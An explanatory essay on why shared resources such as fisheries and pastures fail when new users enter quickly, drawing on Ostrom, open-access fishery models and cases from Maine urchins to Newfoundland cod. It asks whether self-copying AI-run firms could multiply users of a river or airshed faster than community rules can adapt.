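# Rapid entry of new users, the collapse of shared resources, and what it implies for firms that copy themselves

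## Shared resources, community rules and firms that can copy themselves

Fishing villages, herders and irrigating farmers have long shared resources that nobody owns alone. Some have kept a fishery, a pasture or a canal productive for centuries under rules they made themselves, while others have fished, grazed or pumped until little remained. Since the late 1960s many researchers have studied why these outcomes differ, and they repeatedly cite fast growth in the number of users as a cause of failure. Firms run by artificial intelligence (AI) could create the same problem if they might one day start copies of themselves, because they could multiply the users of a river or an airshed much faster than births or migration do.

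### Harvests and sinks

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and where one person's use leaves less for everyone else. In a fishery, for example, keeping boats off a stretch of sea takes patrols and money, and a fish that one boat catches is no longer available to the others. Once caught, though, a fish is easy to guard and sell. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) treats this as part of the problem, because the harvester receives the full price of the fish while everyone who fishes there shares the loss from a smaller stock.

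People can overuse a resource by adding to it as well as by taking from it. A river that carries off a factory's effluent, or the air that takes up its smoke, is a sink, and each discharge uses up some of its capacity to absorb the next. Many rivers are harmed by both pumping and dumping. Researchers have studied sinks less thoroughly than harvests, and this gap matters for firms because a new plant will probably strain air and water at least as much as fish. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) gives the ozone layer as an example of a sink that has been managed successfully. Concentrations of ozone-depleting substances were rising faster than those of carbon dioxide until states signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987; the rise slowed by the early 1990s and then appears to have stopped.

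Communities that share a common-pool resource have to deal with free riding as well as overuse. Rules that protect the resource help every user, including those who did nothing to write or enforce them, so each user has a reason to leave that work to others. A community has to solve this problem before it can have rules that apply to newcomers.

### Open access and common property

Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) prompted most of the modern research. Hardin imagined herders on a shared pasture. Suppose that one more animal earns its owner 100 but does 300 of damage to the grazing, which ten herders share equally. The owner bears 30 of the damage and gains 70 overall, so the owner adds the animal, although the group as a whole loses 200. Every other herder reasons the same way. With a hundred herders, the owner's share of the damage drops to 3, and restraint becomes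 even less rewarding. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all" and saw only two solutions, government control and private ownership.

The herders in this story face no limit on entry or on the size of their herds. This is open access, where anyone may use the resource. Common property, by contrast, is held by a defined group that makes rules for its members and excludes others. Scholars who knew such groups from field work objected that Hardin had confused the two. Two of them, Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, wrote in 1975 that "common property is not everyone's property". Dietz and colleagues observe in their 2003 review that even the herders on the commons behind Hardin's metaphor had built self-governing institutions to protect the pasture.

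"Common-pool" therefore describes a resource, while "common property" describes an arrangement that people make for one. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) lists four possible arrangements: open access, group property, individual property and government property. The same pasture could be under any of them, and could change from one to another. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. According to *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999), local limits on entry then lost their legal standing, and the governments lacked the money and staff to replace them, so resources that legally belonged to the state became open to anyone in practice.

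The grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet allow a rough comparison of property rules. Mongolia let herders keep their group property and long seasonal moves. Russia and China imposed state collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided pasture among households. By the late 1990s, about three-quarters of the Russian section had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese section and a tenth of the Mongolian one. Ostrom and colleagues treat the link between these policies and degradation as an association, which seems right because the three countries also differed in other ways.

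No local user of the nationalised forests voted to abandon the old limits. A community can lose its common property simply because nobody can enforce the limit on entry any longer.

### The eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, studied community institutions that had lasted for generations and asked what they had in common. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, explains that the rules themselves yielded no pattern: who counted as a member, what members might take and what they owed in return varied too much from place to place. So she looked instead for features of whole sets of rules. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* presented eight of them as design principles:

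1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who receive more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. A first or minor breach brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious breaches bring heavier ones.
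6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small groups deal with local matters inside larger bodies that deal with the rest.

Long-lived institutions have most of these features, fragile ones have some, and failed ones have very few. Ostrom drew the list from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it is more reliable for describing institutions that lasted than for predicting which ones will, though other researchers have since tested it on further cases.

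Her account of why the principles work is mostly about cheating. A clear boundary lets members recognise an outsider and act. A small fine costs the offender little but shows everyone that breaches are noticed. Members who think a rule is unfair and cannot get it changed may start to cheat when they have the chance. Once some cheat often, others follow, and enforcement either becomes very expensive or fails. However, the principles don't cover how fast newcomers arrive, so a village that satisfies all eight still couldn't tell from them how many it could absorb each year.

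### Conditions that make governance easier

Dietz and colleagues come closer to the question of pace in 2003, because they turn from the rules to the setting. In their judgement governance is easier under five conditions:

- People can monitor the resource and its use at low cost. Trees are easier to watch than fish, and lakes than rivers.
- The resource, the number of users, technology, and economic and social conditions change at moderate rates.
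- Members of the community often meet face to face and belong to dense social networks.
- The community can keep outsiders away from the resource at relatively low cost.
- Users support effective monitoring and enforcement.

Few places in the world meet all five.

It matters that change is moderate because a community fits its rules to particular circumstances. As technology, markets and populations shift, the rules fit less well, and people also find ways around them. The rules therefore have to keep evolving, which Dietz and colleagues liken to a race. They report that local institutions run by stable communities have sustained resources for centuries but "often fail when rapid change occurs". They don't define "moderate" or "rapid" numerically, and growth in the number of users is only one of several kinds of change they have in mind.

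They explain in a parenthesis that easy exclusion of outsiders matters because new entrants add to the harvesting pressure and typically do not understand the rules. It is the only one of the five conditions for which they cite no studies. These two problems can occur separately. A fisher's daughter who buys a second boat adds pressure even though she knows the rules. A stranger who takes over a retiring fisher's boat may not know the rules and may add no pressure. Rapid entry from outside tends to bring both problems.

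Ostrom and colleagues had made the point more fully four years earlier, under the heading of "too rapid inclusion of users". Their example is the jet ski and similar craft, whose annual sales in the United States rose from about 50,000 to more than 150,000 in ten years. Accidents, damage to wildlife and quarrels with homeowners and anglers followed. This is good evidence of crowding and conflict, but not of an established community's rules collapsing. Their remark on migration is more relevant. They say that new arrivals often do not share the residents' understanding of how the resource works or of its rules and norms (shared expectations about how much each user may take). The residents feel threatened and may stop restraining themselves, or even join the race to use up what is left. If that is right, the damage from entry can exceed what the entrants take. But the support for this claim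 is thin, consisting of two references, one of them an anthropological article from 1946.

Ostrom reports that Shui Yan Tang found no statistical relation between group size and performance among irrigation systems that mostly had between 7 and 300 users, and that Wai Fung Lam found none in a larger set of systems in Nepal with up to 475 users. Large groups can evidently manage. But both studies compared existing systems of different sizes, so they don't show what happens when a group grows quickly, for example from 50 users to 400 within a few seasons.

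### Rapid change among Ostrom's threats

In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom lists eight limits of purely local governance. Some users never organise, and some who do will fail. A local elite may take over, or a group may cling to old rules and stagnate. Communities may exclude people unfairly because of who they are, lack scientific information, fall into conflicts that no outside body can settle, or depend on a resource too large for them to control. Groups that do organise may still fail because they cannot adapt quickly enough to prevent collapse.

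The paper of 2000 shows where the delay comes from. A user compares the benefits expected under new rules, $B_N$, with those expected under the old ones, $B_O$, and has reason to support a change only if

$$B_N - B_O > C_1 + C_2 + C_3,$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of devising and agreeing on the rules, $C_2$ the short-term cost of adopting new ways of harvesting, and $C_3$ the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. The change goes through only if this holds for every member of some coalition large enough to adopt it. While the resource is plentiful, the left-hand side is small and nobody bothers. Once the resource is nearly gone, there is little left to gain and the left-hand side is small again. Communities therefore tend to organise in between, after scarcity has become visible, and Ostrom warns that a sudden shock may carry them through that interval before they have adapted. Growth in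 users can do the same. She cites work by Brander and Taylor on Easter Island, in which a population that depends on a slowly renewing resource can outgrow it before people have understood the problem.

Ostrom and colleagues also include accelerating change among the difficulties they foresee in managing global resources such as the climate. Population growth, economic development, the mobility of capital and labour, and new technology push people past environmental thresholds before they notice, and past lessons apply less and less. The other difficulties they foresee include the large number of participants, cultural differences, links between resources, the need for every state to consent to a treaty, and the fact that people cannot move to another planet if they make a mistake on this one.

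But Ostrom also argues that newcomers can help. Migrants bring knowledge of rules tried elsewhere, so a community with more in-migration is more likely to change its rules over time than one that rarely hears a new idea. New settlers may also learn the local rules and follow them. Both benefits take time, however, and Ostrom adds that a group that changes its rules too quickly learns little from one experiment before the next begins.

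### The question of copied firms

A self-copying firm would be run by AI and able to start further firms or plants with the same software, know-how and goals. Such firms could multiply much faster than human communities usually grow. A village growing by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, which leaves most of a generation to teach newcomers and amend rules. If self-copying firms doubled in number every month (an assumption for illustration, not a forecast), one firm would become 4,096 within a year, and each might draw water from the same aquifer or discharge into the same river. Would copying at that speed make it close to certain that community governance breaks down, meaning that its rules no longer hold total use within what the resource can bear?

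Rapid entry can make governance harder without making failure likely. Suppose that one community in ten fails when the number of users is steady and two in ten fail when it grows fast. Most communities still succeed under rapid entry. Saying that governance usually fails under rapid entry means that more than half of communities fail. Saying that failure is "close to certain" means that something like 95 in 100 fail, and a modest share of survivors at comparable rates of growth would refute that claim.

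The five conditions support the modest answer. "Often fail" is a somewhat stronger claim, but it gives no frequency and could be true of a third of all cases. In 1999 Ostrom and her co-authors judged tragedies of the commons to be "real, but not inevitable", which is well short of near-certainty. But they were writing about people, whose numbers usually grow over years. A case for near-certainty would have to show that copies differ from human newcomers, either by arriving before any community could change its rules or by not learning and accepting the rules as new settlers sometimes do.

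## How fast entry depletes a resource

Dietz and colleagues count moderate change in the number of users among the conditions that make governance easier, but a rate of change is moderate only relative to some other rate. For a fish stock or a forest, the obvious comparison is how fast the resource grows back. Economists have compared the two rates in a model of a fishery that anyone may enter. In the model, how fast the boats arrive doesn't affect the number of fish left in the end, but it strongly affects how low the stock falls along the way.

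### Stock, fleet and profit

Let $x$ be the stock of fish, $K$ the largest stock that the waters can support, and $r$ the yearly rate at which a small stock grows when food and space are plentiful. Without fishing, the stock grows by $rx(1 - x/K)$ a year. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or when the waters are nearly full, and it peaks when the stock is half of $K$.

Let $E$ be effort, the total harvesting capacity of the fleet, and $q$ the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes in a year. The whole fleet then takes a share $qE$, the harvest rate, and the stock changes by

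$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right) - qEx.$$

If the fleet stays the same size, the stock settles where growth equals catch, at $x = K(1 - qE/r)$. When $qE = r/2$, the stock settles at half of $K$ and the fleet catches $rK/4$ a year, the maximum sustainable yield. When $qE$ reaches $r$, the fleet takes fish faster than any remaining stock can replace them, and if it stays that large, the stock falls toward zero.

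The biologist Milner Schaefer supplied this account of the fish in the 1950s. The economics came from Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, who argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation really reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent here means the income that remains after every cost, including a normal wage for the crew and a normal return on the boat. The owner of a private lake could charge for access and keep that surplus. On the open sea nobody can charge, so any surplus attracts more boats until it has gone. If fish sell for $p$ a tonne and a unit of effort costs $c$ a year, a unit of effort earns $pqx$ and breaks even when

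$$x^* = \frac{c}{pq}.$$

Gordon's fishery is already at rest. Smith (1974), in *Economics of Production from Natural Resources*, a reprint of an article from 1968, describes recovery from fish, timber, petroleum and minerals as a process over time. In the fishery version, boats enter while fishing pays and leave when it does not:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = nE\,(pqx - c).$$

The number $n$ measures how strongly the fleet responds to profit, so a larger $n$ means faster entry. Setting both equations to zero gives a final stock of $x^* = c/(pq)$ and a final fleet of $E^* = (r/q)(1 - x^*/K)$. Neither depends on $n$, so fast and slow entry lead to the same final stock and fleet size. Prices and technology do affect the outcome. The final stock halves if the price $p$ doubles or if better gear doubles $q$.

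### Overshoot

Boat owners in this model look only at today's profit. They keep entering as long as the stock is above the break-even level, $c/(pq)$, even if the fleet is already larger than the waters can support. The fleet is therefore largest when fishing stops being profitable, and the stock keeps falling until enough boats have left. If entry is slow enough, the stock declines steadily to the break-even level and does not fall below it.

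*The Dynamics of an Open Access Fishery* (Bjørndal and Conrad, 1987) gives a numerical example that runs in yearly steps, which suits fisheries where owners decide once a season whether to fit out their boats. The waters can hold 250,000 units of fish, $r$ is 0.5, and the fleet starts at 1,000 boats. The break-even stock is about 79,000 units, or 32 percent of the full stock. The fishery spirals in to that level when $n$ is 0.0001, but cycles around it indefinitely when $n$ is 0.000175.

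Iterating their equations also shows how far the stock first falls. With slower entry, the fleet peaks at about 16,600 boats, against a final fleet of 9,000, and the stock drops to 13.5 percent of capacity in the twelfth year. With faster entry, the fleet peaks at about 25,400 boats and the stock drops to 5.4 percent in the eighth year. Entry speed doesn't affect the final outcome when everything adjusts continuously. In yearly steps, however, if entry is fast enough, the fleet never settles at the equilibrium, even though the equilibrium itself is unchanged.

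A stock that follows Schaefer's equation can recover from any level above zero. Real populations may have a minimum viable level, below which deaths outnumber births and the stock keeps shrinking even if everyone stops fishing. Suppose that this level is 10 percent of capacity and that growth above it follows the same equation. The slower fleet then leaves the stock above the minimum and it recovers, while the faster fleet pushes it below the minimum and it dies out, even though price, cost and fish are the same in both cases. If the model runs in yearly steps, a large enough fleet can also wipe out the stock by taking all of it, including its growth, in a single season.

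The legal scholar Jason Scott Johnston thinks people worry too much about rapid entry destroying shared resources. In *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use* (2005), he argues that open access usually produces cycles: good catches attract harvesters, harvesters thin the stock, poor catches drive them out, and the stock recovers. The stock collapses only if it falls below a viable population, which he says depends on how quickly harvesters leave compared with how quickly the stock regrows. He blames governments for the worst collapses, because subsidies keep people fishing after it stops being profitable.

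The argument about exit seems right, and Canada's northern cod fits it. Dietz and colleagues recount that during the 1980s, before the stock collapsed, the government set generous catch limits, let the number of licensed fishers grow considerably and subsidised new vessels. But Johnston's cycles offer limited reassurance, because both fleets in the example above were free to leave and the faster one still drove the stock down to a twentieth of capacity. Johnston also extends the model to pollution, assuming that dirty air and water make the polluters themselves less productive. If pollution doesn't have that effect, polluters have no such reason to leave.

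More foresight wouldn't necessarily help either. In *An Open-Access Fishery with Rational Expectations*, Berck and Perloff found that owners who respond to current conditions enter only when the stock is above its final level, while owners who correctly foresee the future may enter when it is far below that level, provided the fleet is small. Presumably these owners expect the fish to recover and want to be there when that happens.

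### Counting in doublings

Now suppose that capacity simply keeps doubling, as it might in the early years of a boom when everyone is making money. Let $r$ be 0.2 a year and let the fleet begin by taking 1 percent of the stock a year, so $qE = 0.01$. It has to grow tenfold to reach the level of maximum sustainable yield, $qE = 0.1$, and twentyfold to reach the level that eventually empties the waters, $qE = 0.2$. That takes

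$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2 20 \approx 4.3$$

doublings. One doubling separates the fleet with the best lasting catch from the fleet that leaves nothing. This would be so for any species and any starting fleet, because $r$ is always twice $r/2$. A slow-growing species reaches both levels sooner, but the gap between them is still one doubling.

The stock falls with a lag. The table gives the calendar times and how much of the full stock remains at each. The remaining stock comes from solving the stock equation numerically, starting at 95 percent, the level that a harvest rate of 0.01 would maintain.

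| Capacity doubles every | Reaches maximum sustainable yield after | Stock at that time | Reaches the emptying level after | Stock at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten years | 33 years | 66% | 43 years | 39% |
| year | 3.3 years | 87% | 4.3 years | 78% |
| month | 3.3 months | 94% | 4.3 months | 93% |

If the fleet doubles every ten years, fishers see the stock thin out for decades, and it halves by about year 40, when the fleet is still a fifth below the emptying level. If the fleet doubles every year, the stock halves late in the sixth year, when the fleet is about three times the emptying level. If it doubles every month, the stock halves just after the ninth month, when the fleet is about 28 times that level. No national fleet grows that fast, but the fleet in a single bay might for a while, if existing boats move in from elsewhere.

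Profit does little to slow entry here, because it depends on the stock, and the stock has barely changed. In the monthly case, when the fleet becomes large enough to empty the stock, each boat still catches about 98 percent of what it caught at the start. Users who wait for poor catches before discussing limits will start very late.

If the monthly fleet stopped growing exactly at the emptying level, the stock would take more than four years to fall to half its full size, which is enough time to lay up boats. A short doubling time is dangerous because the fleet keeps growing past that level.

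### Herring in the North Sea

In 1963, Norwegian boats began fishing North Sea herring with purse seines, large nets that close around a school. Anyone could join the fishery, and by the mid-1970s the stock was severely depleted. Bjørndal and Conrad fitted the model to data from 1963 to 1977 and found two departures from the textbook version, both of which worsen the depletion.

Herring gather in schools, which boats can find electronically even when few are left. By one estimate, a fleet's catch rises with the stock to the power 0.56, compared with a power of 1 in the textbook model. When the stock halves, the catch of a given fleet falls by only about a third, so owners have less reason to leave. The catch also rises with the number of boats to the power 1.36, so doubling the fleet multiplies the catch by about two and a half. The likely reason is that crews tell each other where the schools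 are, so each new boat takes fish but also helps the others find them.

The stock would have settled at about 430,000 tonnes, with 393 boats, if prices and costs had stayed at their 1975 levels. When Bjørndal and Conrad ran the model with each year's prices and costs, the stock fell below that level and was still falling in 1977. Norwegian boats had been leaving quickly since 1968, but those that stayed seemed able to catch more than the stock could replace. Norway and the European Economic Community then closed the fishery until 1981. Scientists estimated the stock at 600,000 tonnes in 1983.

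If the fishery had stayed open and the price had risen from 735 kroner a tonne in 1975 to 2,000 in 1978, the simulated herring would have died out in 1983. The 1978 price is a guess, and the simulation probably exaggerates the last stage of the decline, since biologists estimated that the real stock after 1973 was larger than the simulated one. The finding about schools seems more reliable. It means that for some species even Johnston's remedy, letting boats leave when catches fall, can work too slowly.

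### Sea urchins and roving bandits

Unlike the herring boats, which worked one sea, some harvesters deplete one place and move to the next. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006), in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, argue that such exploitation can run down stocks faster than regulators can respond. The economist Mancur Olson first used the phrase "roving bandits". The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* applies it to long-distance harvesters and market forces that have no tie to a place and so no reason to conserve what lives there.

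The main example in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*, by Johnson, Wilson and colleagues, is the trade in sea urchins, whose roe is a delicacy in Japan. After its own urchin stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, Japan imported urchins from one coast after another, including Korea, the Pacific coast of North America and Chile. Buyers reached Maine in 1987. Hardly anyone had fished urchins there, and they covered large parts of the shallow sea floor because their predators had largely gone.

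Maine's fishers landed 1.4 million pounds of urchins in 1987 and about 42 million in 1993. Landings rose thirtyfold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. That is close to the yearly row of the table, though the table is for capacity, not catches. By 1994, nearly 3,000 licensed divers and draggers were fishing for urchins. Landings had fallen to 25.8 million pounds by 1996 and to 1.45 million by 2009, when 411 people were still in the fishery.

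The state began to require a special permit in 1992, added a minimum size and a closed summer season in 1993, and stopped issuing new licences in 1994, a year after the peak. A joint advisory council of fishers and scientists followed in 1996. None of these measures stopped the decline. The blog post *Marine resources and property rights* (2006) quotes Berkes and colleagues, who explain the delay by noting that a new export market is "almost always a surprise to managers" and that a small stock may vanish before anyone notices a problem.

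Johnson and colleagues add that the rules applied at the wrong scale. Urchins live on separate rocky ledges, and a fishery can strip one ledge while the next is still full. According to landings records, harvesters worked along the coast from west to east, county by county. According to interviews with four fishers, a buyer and two government scientists, they also worked ledge by ledge, and did so even faster. A cap on licences for half the coast still let any licence holder dive on any ledge there, so each ledge remained under open access.

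Maine's urchin fishery may also be an example of a stock with a minimum viable level. After divers cleared a ledge of urchins, kelp grew back and sheltered large crabs that ate young urchins. The ledges did not refill, even though there was no shortage of urchin larvae. Johnston's cycles depend on the stock recovering once harvesters leave, but a stock in this state doesn't recover just because they leave.

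In Maine, the roving bandit was mostly market demand, which moved from coast to coast while the state's own fishers did much of the harvesting. The boom did not destroy an old community institution, because there had been almost no urchin fishery to govern. The case is good evidence that a boom can move faster than people can make the first rules, but not that it can break rules already in place. Maine's lobster fishers, who had their own rules, kept their fishery. *Linkages and multilevel systems for matching governance and ecology* (2010) concludes that no single measure stops roving bandits, but that local fishing rights combined with higher-level institutions can slow them down.

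### How soon new fisheries peak

If buyers and gear now move faster than they used to, newer fisheries should peak sooner. Anderson, Flemming and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Global Expansion of Invertebrate Fisheries* (2011), using catch records from 1950 to 2004 for urchins, sea cucumbers, squid, crabs and other invertebrates. They measured how long each country's fishery for a given group took to reach its first peak in catch. They used the first peak because older fisheries have had more time to reach a later, higher one. For fisheries that had not yet peaked, they drew plausible times to peak from the other fisheries, and repeated this a thousand times.

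Sea cucumber fisheries took about 6 years less, give or take 3, to reach their first peak in the 1990s than in the 1950s. Anderson and colleagues suggest better technology and growing demand as causes, and doubt that research and management can keep up. They also found that fisheries tended to develop later in countries farther from Hong Kong, the main market, which is consistent with buyers working outwards.

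These records measure catch, which is an imperfect guide to entry or to the state of a stock. Catch can peak because the animals are running out, but also because a government limits fishing, a market shifts or the climate changes. By 2004, 21 percent of the fisheries were classed as "over-exploited or restrictively managed" and another 13 percent as "collapsed or closed". Each label covers two possibilities because a ruined fishery and a strictly regulated one can't be told apart from catch data. Booms probably did become quicker, but that doesn't show that more of them ended in ruin.

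Over the same half-century, fishing also spread from the coasts of the North Atlantic and West Pacific into the Southern Hemisphere and the high seas (Swartz, Sala and colleagues, 2010, *The Spatial Expansion and Ecological Footprint of Fisheries (1950 to Present)*). While new grounds remain, the total catch can keep rising even as one place after another declines.

### The dispute over large predatory fish

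Myers and Worm's *Rapid worldwide depletion of predatory fish communities* (2003) is the source of the best-known figure for the speed of depletion. They reported that industrial fishing typically cut the biomass of large predatory fish by 80 percent within 15 years, and that only about 10 percent of the original biomass remained. Dietz and colleagues repeated the claim later that year.

Myers and Worm gathered records that reached back to the start of industrial fishing for thirteen fish communities. Four were on continental shelves, where they mostly had research surveys with standard trawl nets. Nine were in the open ocean, where they had the catch rates of Japanese longliners, boats that trail long lines of baited hooks. To each they fitted a curve on which biomass falls from its starting level $N(0)$ towards a remaining share $\delta$:

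$$N(t) = N(0)\left[(1 - \delta)e^{-at} + \delta\right].$$

On average, the rate of decline $a$ was 16 percent a year and $\delta$ was 10 percent. At those values, 18 percent of the starting biomass remains after 15 years. The lowest estimate of $a$ was 4 percent a year, on the Southern Grand Banks off Newfoundland. The estimate was 31 percent in the temperate Indian Ocean and higher still off South Georgia, where boats depleted the fish on a narrow shelf in two years.

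Tuna scientists objected within weeks. The University of Hawaii's *Changes in the Biomass of Large Pelagic Predators*, a web page maintained by critics of the article, lists their replies. Their main complaint is that Myers and Worm combined catches of different species and treated catch per hook as a measure of how many fish there were. Catch per hook can fall faster than the population if, for example, the first boats go to the richest grounds or the first hooks take the fish that bite most readily. In 2006 four of the critics published estimates for eight stocks of large predators in the Pacific. Current biomass ranged from 36 to 91 percent of the level expected without fishing, far above 10 percent.

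Myers and Worm had argued that their figures, if anything, understated the decline, because early lines filled up with fish and so underestimated the original numbers, and because later boats were better at finding fish. For Pacific tuna, the critics' approach looks more trustworthy because it assesses each stock separately, and the global figure of 10 percent is not safe to use. But the objection about hooks does not apply to the research trawls on the continental shelves. In the Gulf of Thailand, those surveys recorded a 60 percent loss of large finfish, sharks and skates in the first five years of industrial trawling.

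## How communities keep new users out, and how that fails

The divers who stripped Maine's sea floor of urchins could move to any ledge because nobody had the right to send them away. In many older fisheries and pastures, somebody does have the right to turn new users away.

### How a boundary works

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, retells Anthony Davis's study of a fishing village in Nova Scotia that he calls Port Lameron Harbour. Its 99 fishers, most from families that have fished there for generations, claim waters that run about 20 kilometres along the coast and 25 out to sea. They tolerate some neighbours in good years but turn them away when fish are scarce. Once, a man from another harbour laid his gear across a local fisherman's line. The local man complained over citizen-band radio, other Port Lameron fishers joined in, and the stranger, realising they might cut his gear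 loose, apologised.

The villagers of Port Lameron decided who could fish and turned an intruder away themselves, but no outside authority backed them. Canada's fisheries department treated the whole eastern coast as open access, which is why Ostrom classes the village's rules as fragile.

In February 1483, residents of the Swiss village of Törbel signed articles under which an outsider who bought land there gained no right to the alp (the high summer pasture), the common lands or the timber. The existing inhabitants kept the power to admit an outsider as a member. A rule of 1517 also barred members from sending more cows to the alp than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to look for them. Counting the cows was easy because herdsmen looked after them all together and each family's share of the summer's cheese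 depended on how many it had sent. Swiss villages and cantons accept such associations as legitimate.

The rule of 1517 matters as much as the one of 1483, because a community that bars strangers can still outgrow its pasture. Törbel's families also limited their own numbers by marrying late, spacing births and emigrating, until population growth in the nineteenth century put the land under severe pressure. Japanese mountain villages dealt with the same problem by giving each household one set of rights to the common forest and meadow, whatever the household's size. A household also needed the village's permission to split in two, so a large family gained no extra rights. Margaret McKean, who studied these villages, had not found any commons there that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons.

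Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, and neither includes a rush of outsiders. Robert Netting, the anthropologist who studied Törbel, argues that common ownership suits land that yields little per hectare. Few outsiders may therefore have wanted the alp badly enough to challenge the rule.

### A limit that officials did not enforce

At Mawelle, a village of about 300 fishers on the southern tip of Sri Lanka, both outsiders and insiders wanted more access. The villagers fished from the beach with seines, nets half a mile long that cost about three times a household's yearly income and took at least eight men to haul. The beach had room for two nets at a time, so the villagers had worked out a queue that gave every net a turn at the best launching site at dawn, when catches were largest and prices highest. Paul Alexander, whose fieldwork Ostrom relies on, saw no dispute over this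 order in his two years there, although three men were murdered in the village in that time.

The queue gave each net a turn at the beach, but it didn't limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, and early on there were about twenty nets, so one share brought 1/160 of the year's catch. Two sons who inherited a share jointly would get 1/320 each. If one of them instead helped build a twenty-first net, each would have a full share worth 1/168. Every family with two sons had a reason to add a net, and the other owners bore most of the loss.

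A national law of 1933 capped nets at the number already in use, which was 32 at Mawelle. The law also let people from outside the fishing families buy shares. Then a new road and an ice factory opened up the market for fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. Nobody enforced the cap, and by 1945 the village had 71 nets. The number of nets had grown by about 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in roughly ten years.

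Many villagers saw what was happening and petitioned the government's local agent to enforce the law. He agreed in 1946, when there were 77 nets, and his decision slowed growth to seven more nets in almost two decades. In 1964 an entrepreneur named David Mahattea, who had found it hard to buy shares, went to his member of parliament instead. On registration day his followers brought nets borrowed from another village, and the revenue officer registered them after first refusing. A rival leader backed the opposition party at the next election and got nets of his own when the party won. Together the two factions added 24 nets, bringing the total to 108.

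The other fishers nearly kept the new nets out. One family had shares in both net 1 and net 84, the last of the older nets. When net 84's turn came, the family launched net 1 instead, which restarted the queue before the new nets could join it. When the queue came round again in 1966, boats from the two sides fought at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. The government then froze the number of nets at 108.

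Ostrom estimates that the villagers could have made good use of 20 to 30 nets. In 1971 the average net went into the water seven times. The owner of a single share now fished in the rich season only about one year in three, and in the other years earned less than he needed to live on. Poorer owners sold to people who could afford shares in several nets spaced along the queue. Ostrom describes a loss of income here, not a collapse of the fish stock. She blames the villagers' lack of power to set and enforce their own limit. That seems right but incomplete, because the villagers were also divided. Local factions asked for the new nets, and the government gave in.

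### Governments that added boats

At Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, the government went further and helped pay for the new boats. The town had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s, when the government encouraged some local fishers to build trawlers and rarely kept them outside the three-mile limit meant to protect small boats. The first trawlers made money and attracted others. The total catch stayed about the same, but the catch per unit of effort fell sharply, until the fleet as a whole earned less than it cost to run. A local cooperative tried to settle the quarrels among trawler crews, small-boat fishers and new entrants, but it no longer existed by 1983, when about 400 fishers were working at Bodrum.

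The larger Bay of Izmir had 1,800 fishers and 700 small boats in the same year. The coast guard patrolled the harbour, so trawlers were not the problem. Turkey required a licence to fish but did not limit the number of licences, and a city of more than a million people bought the catch. Several cooperatives each represented a different group of fishers, and they had no body in which to agree on a common rule. Ostrom does not attribute either failure to a single cause. She points to the size of the groups and their conflicting interests as well as to the government. She uses Fikret Berkes's counts, which cover only one year, so they can't show how fast either fleet grew.

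Canada shut outsiders out of its northern cod and still lost the fishery. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), people had fished this stock off Newfoundland and Labrador for at least four centuries. Foreign fleets then did great damage, and the harvestable biomass fell by 82 percent between 1962 and 1977, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 miles from the coast, which put most of the grounds under its own rules.

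Canadian fishers took the foreigners' place. According to a text from about 1979, posted by the fishers' union FFAW (2024), inshore crews were probably already using more cod traps than at their old peak of about 4,000, although the inshore catch was still far below its peak. Across Newfoundland, the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, or about 15 percent a year. But by one estimate that Ostrom cites, only 11,197 people were actually fishing. The rest wanted a licence in case the government later closed registration. Expecting a limit may therefore lead more people to sign up before it takes effect.

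The government kept adding licences and vessel subsidies in the 1980s, but Dietz and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to poor information. Official assessments treated the cod as one stock and relied on catches by offshore boats, while inshore fishers, whose fish were getting smaller, doubted the figures. Catch limits were based on those assessments, so entry was only part of the cause. On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister banned commercial fishing for northern cod. The first estimate, that 9,000 fishers and 10,000 plant workers would lose their work, proved too low, according to Schrank and Roy's *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (2013). A chronology by Memorial University Libraries lists the ban as a two-year measure, but it lasted for decades.

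### Limits that came after the rush

The Galápagos Islands had no rule on sea cucumbers when fishers from mainland Ecuador arrived in 1991. The fishers had depleted their own sea cucumbers, which sell as a delicacy in Asia. Toral-Granda (2008), in *Galapagos Islands*, describes a gold rush in which many of the mainlanders fished illegally and fought with residents over access. The government banned the fishery in 1992. Under pressure from fishers, the government reopened it in 1994 with a quota of 500,000 animals, but the fishers took between 8 and 12 million before the government could close it again.

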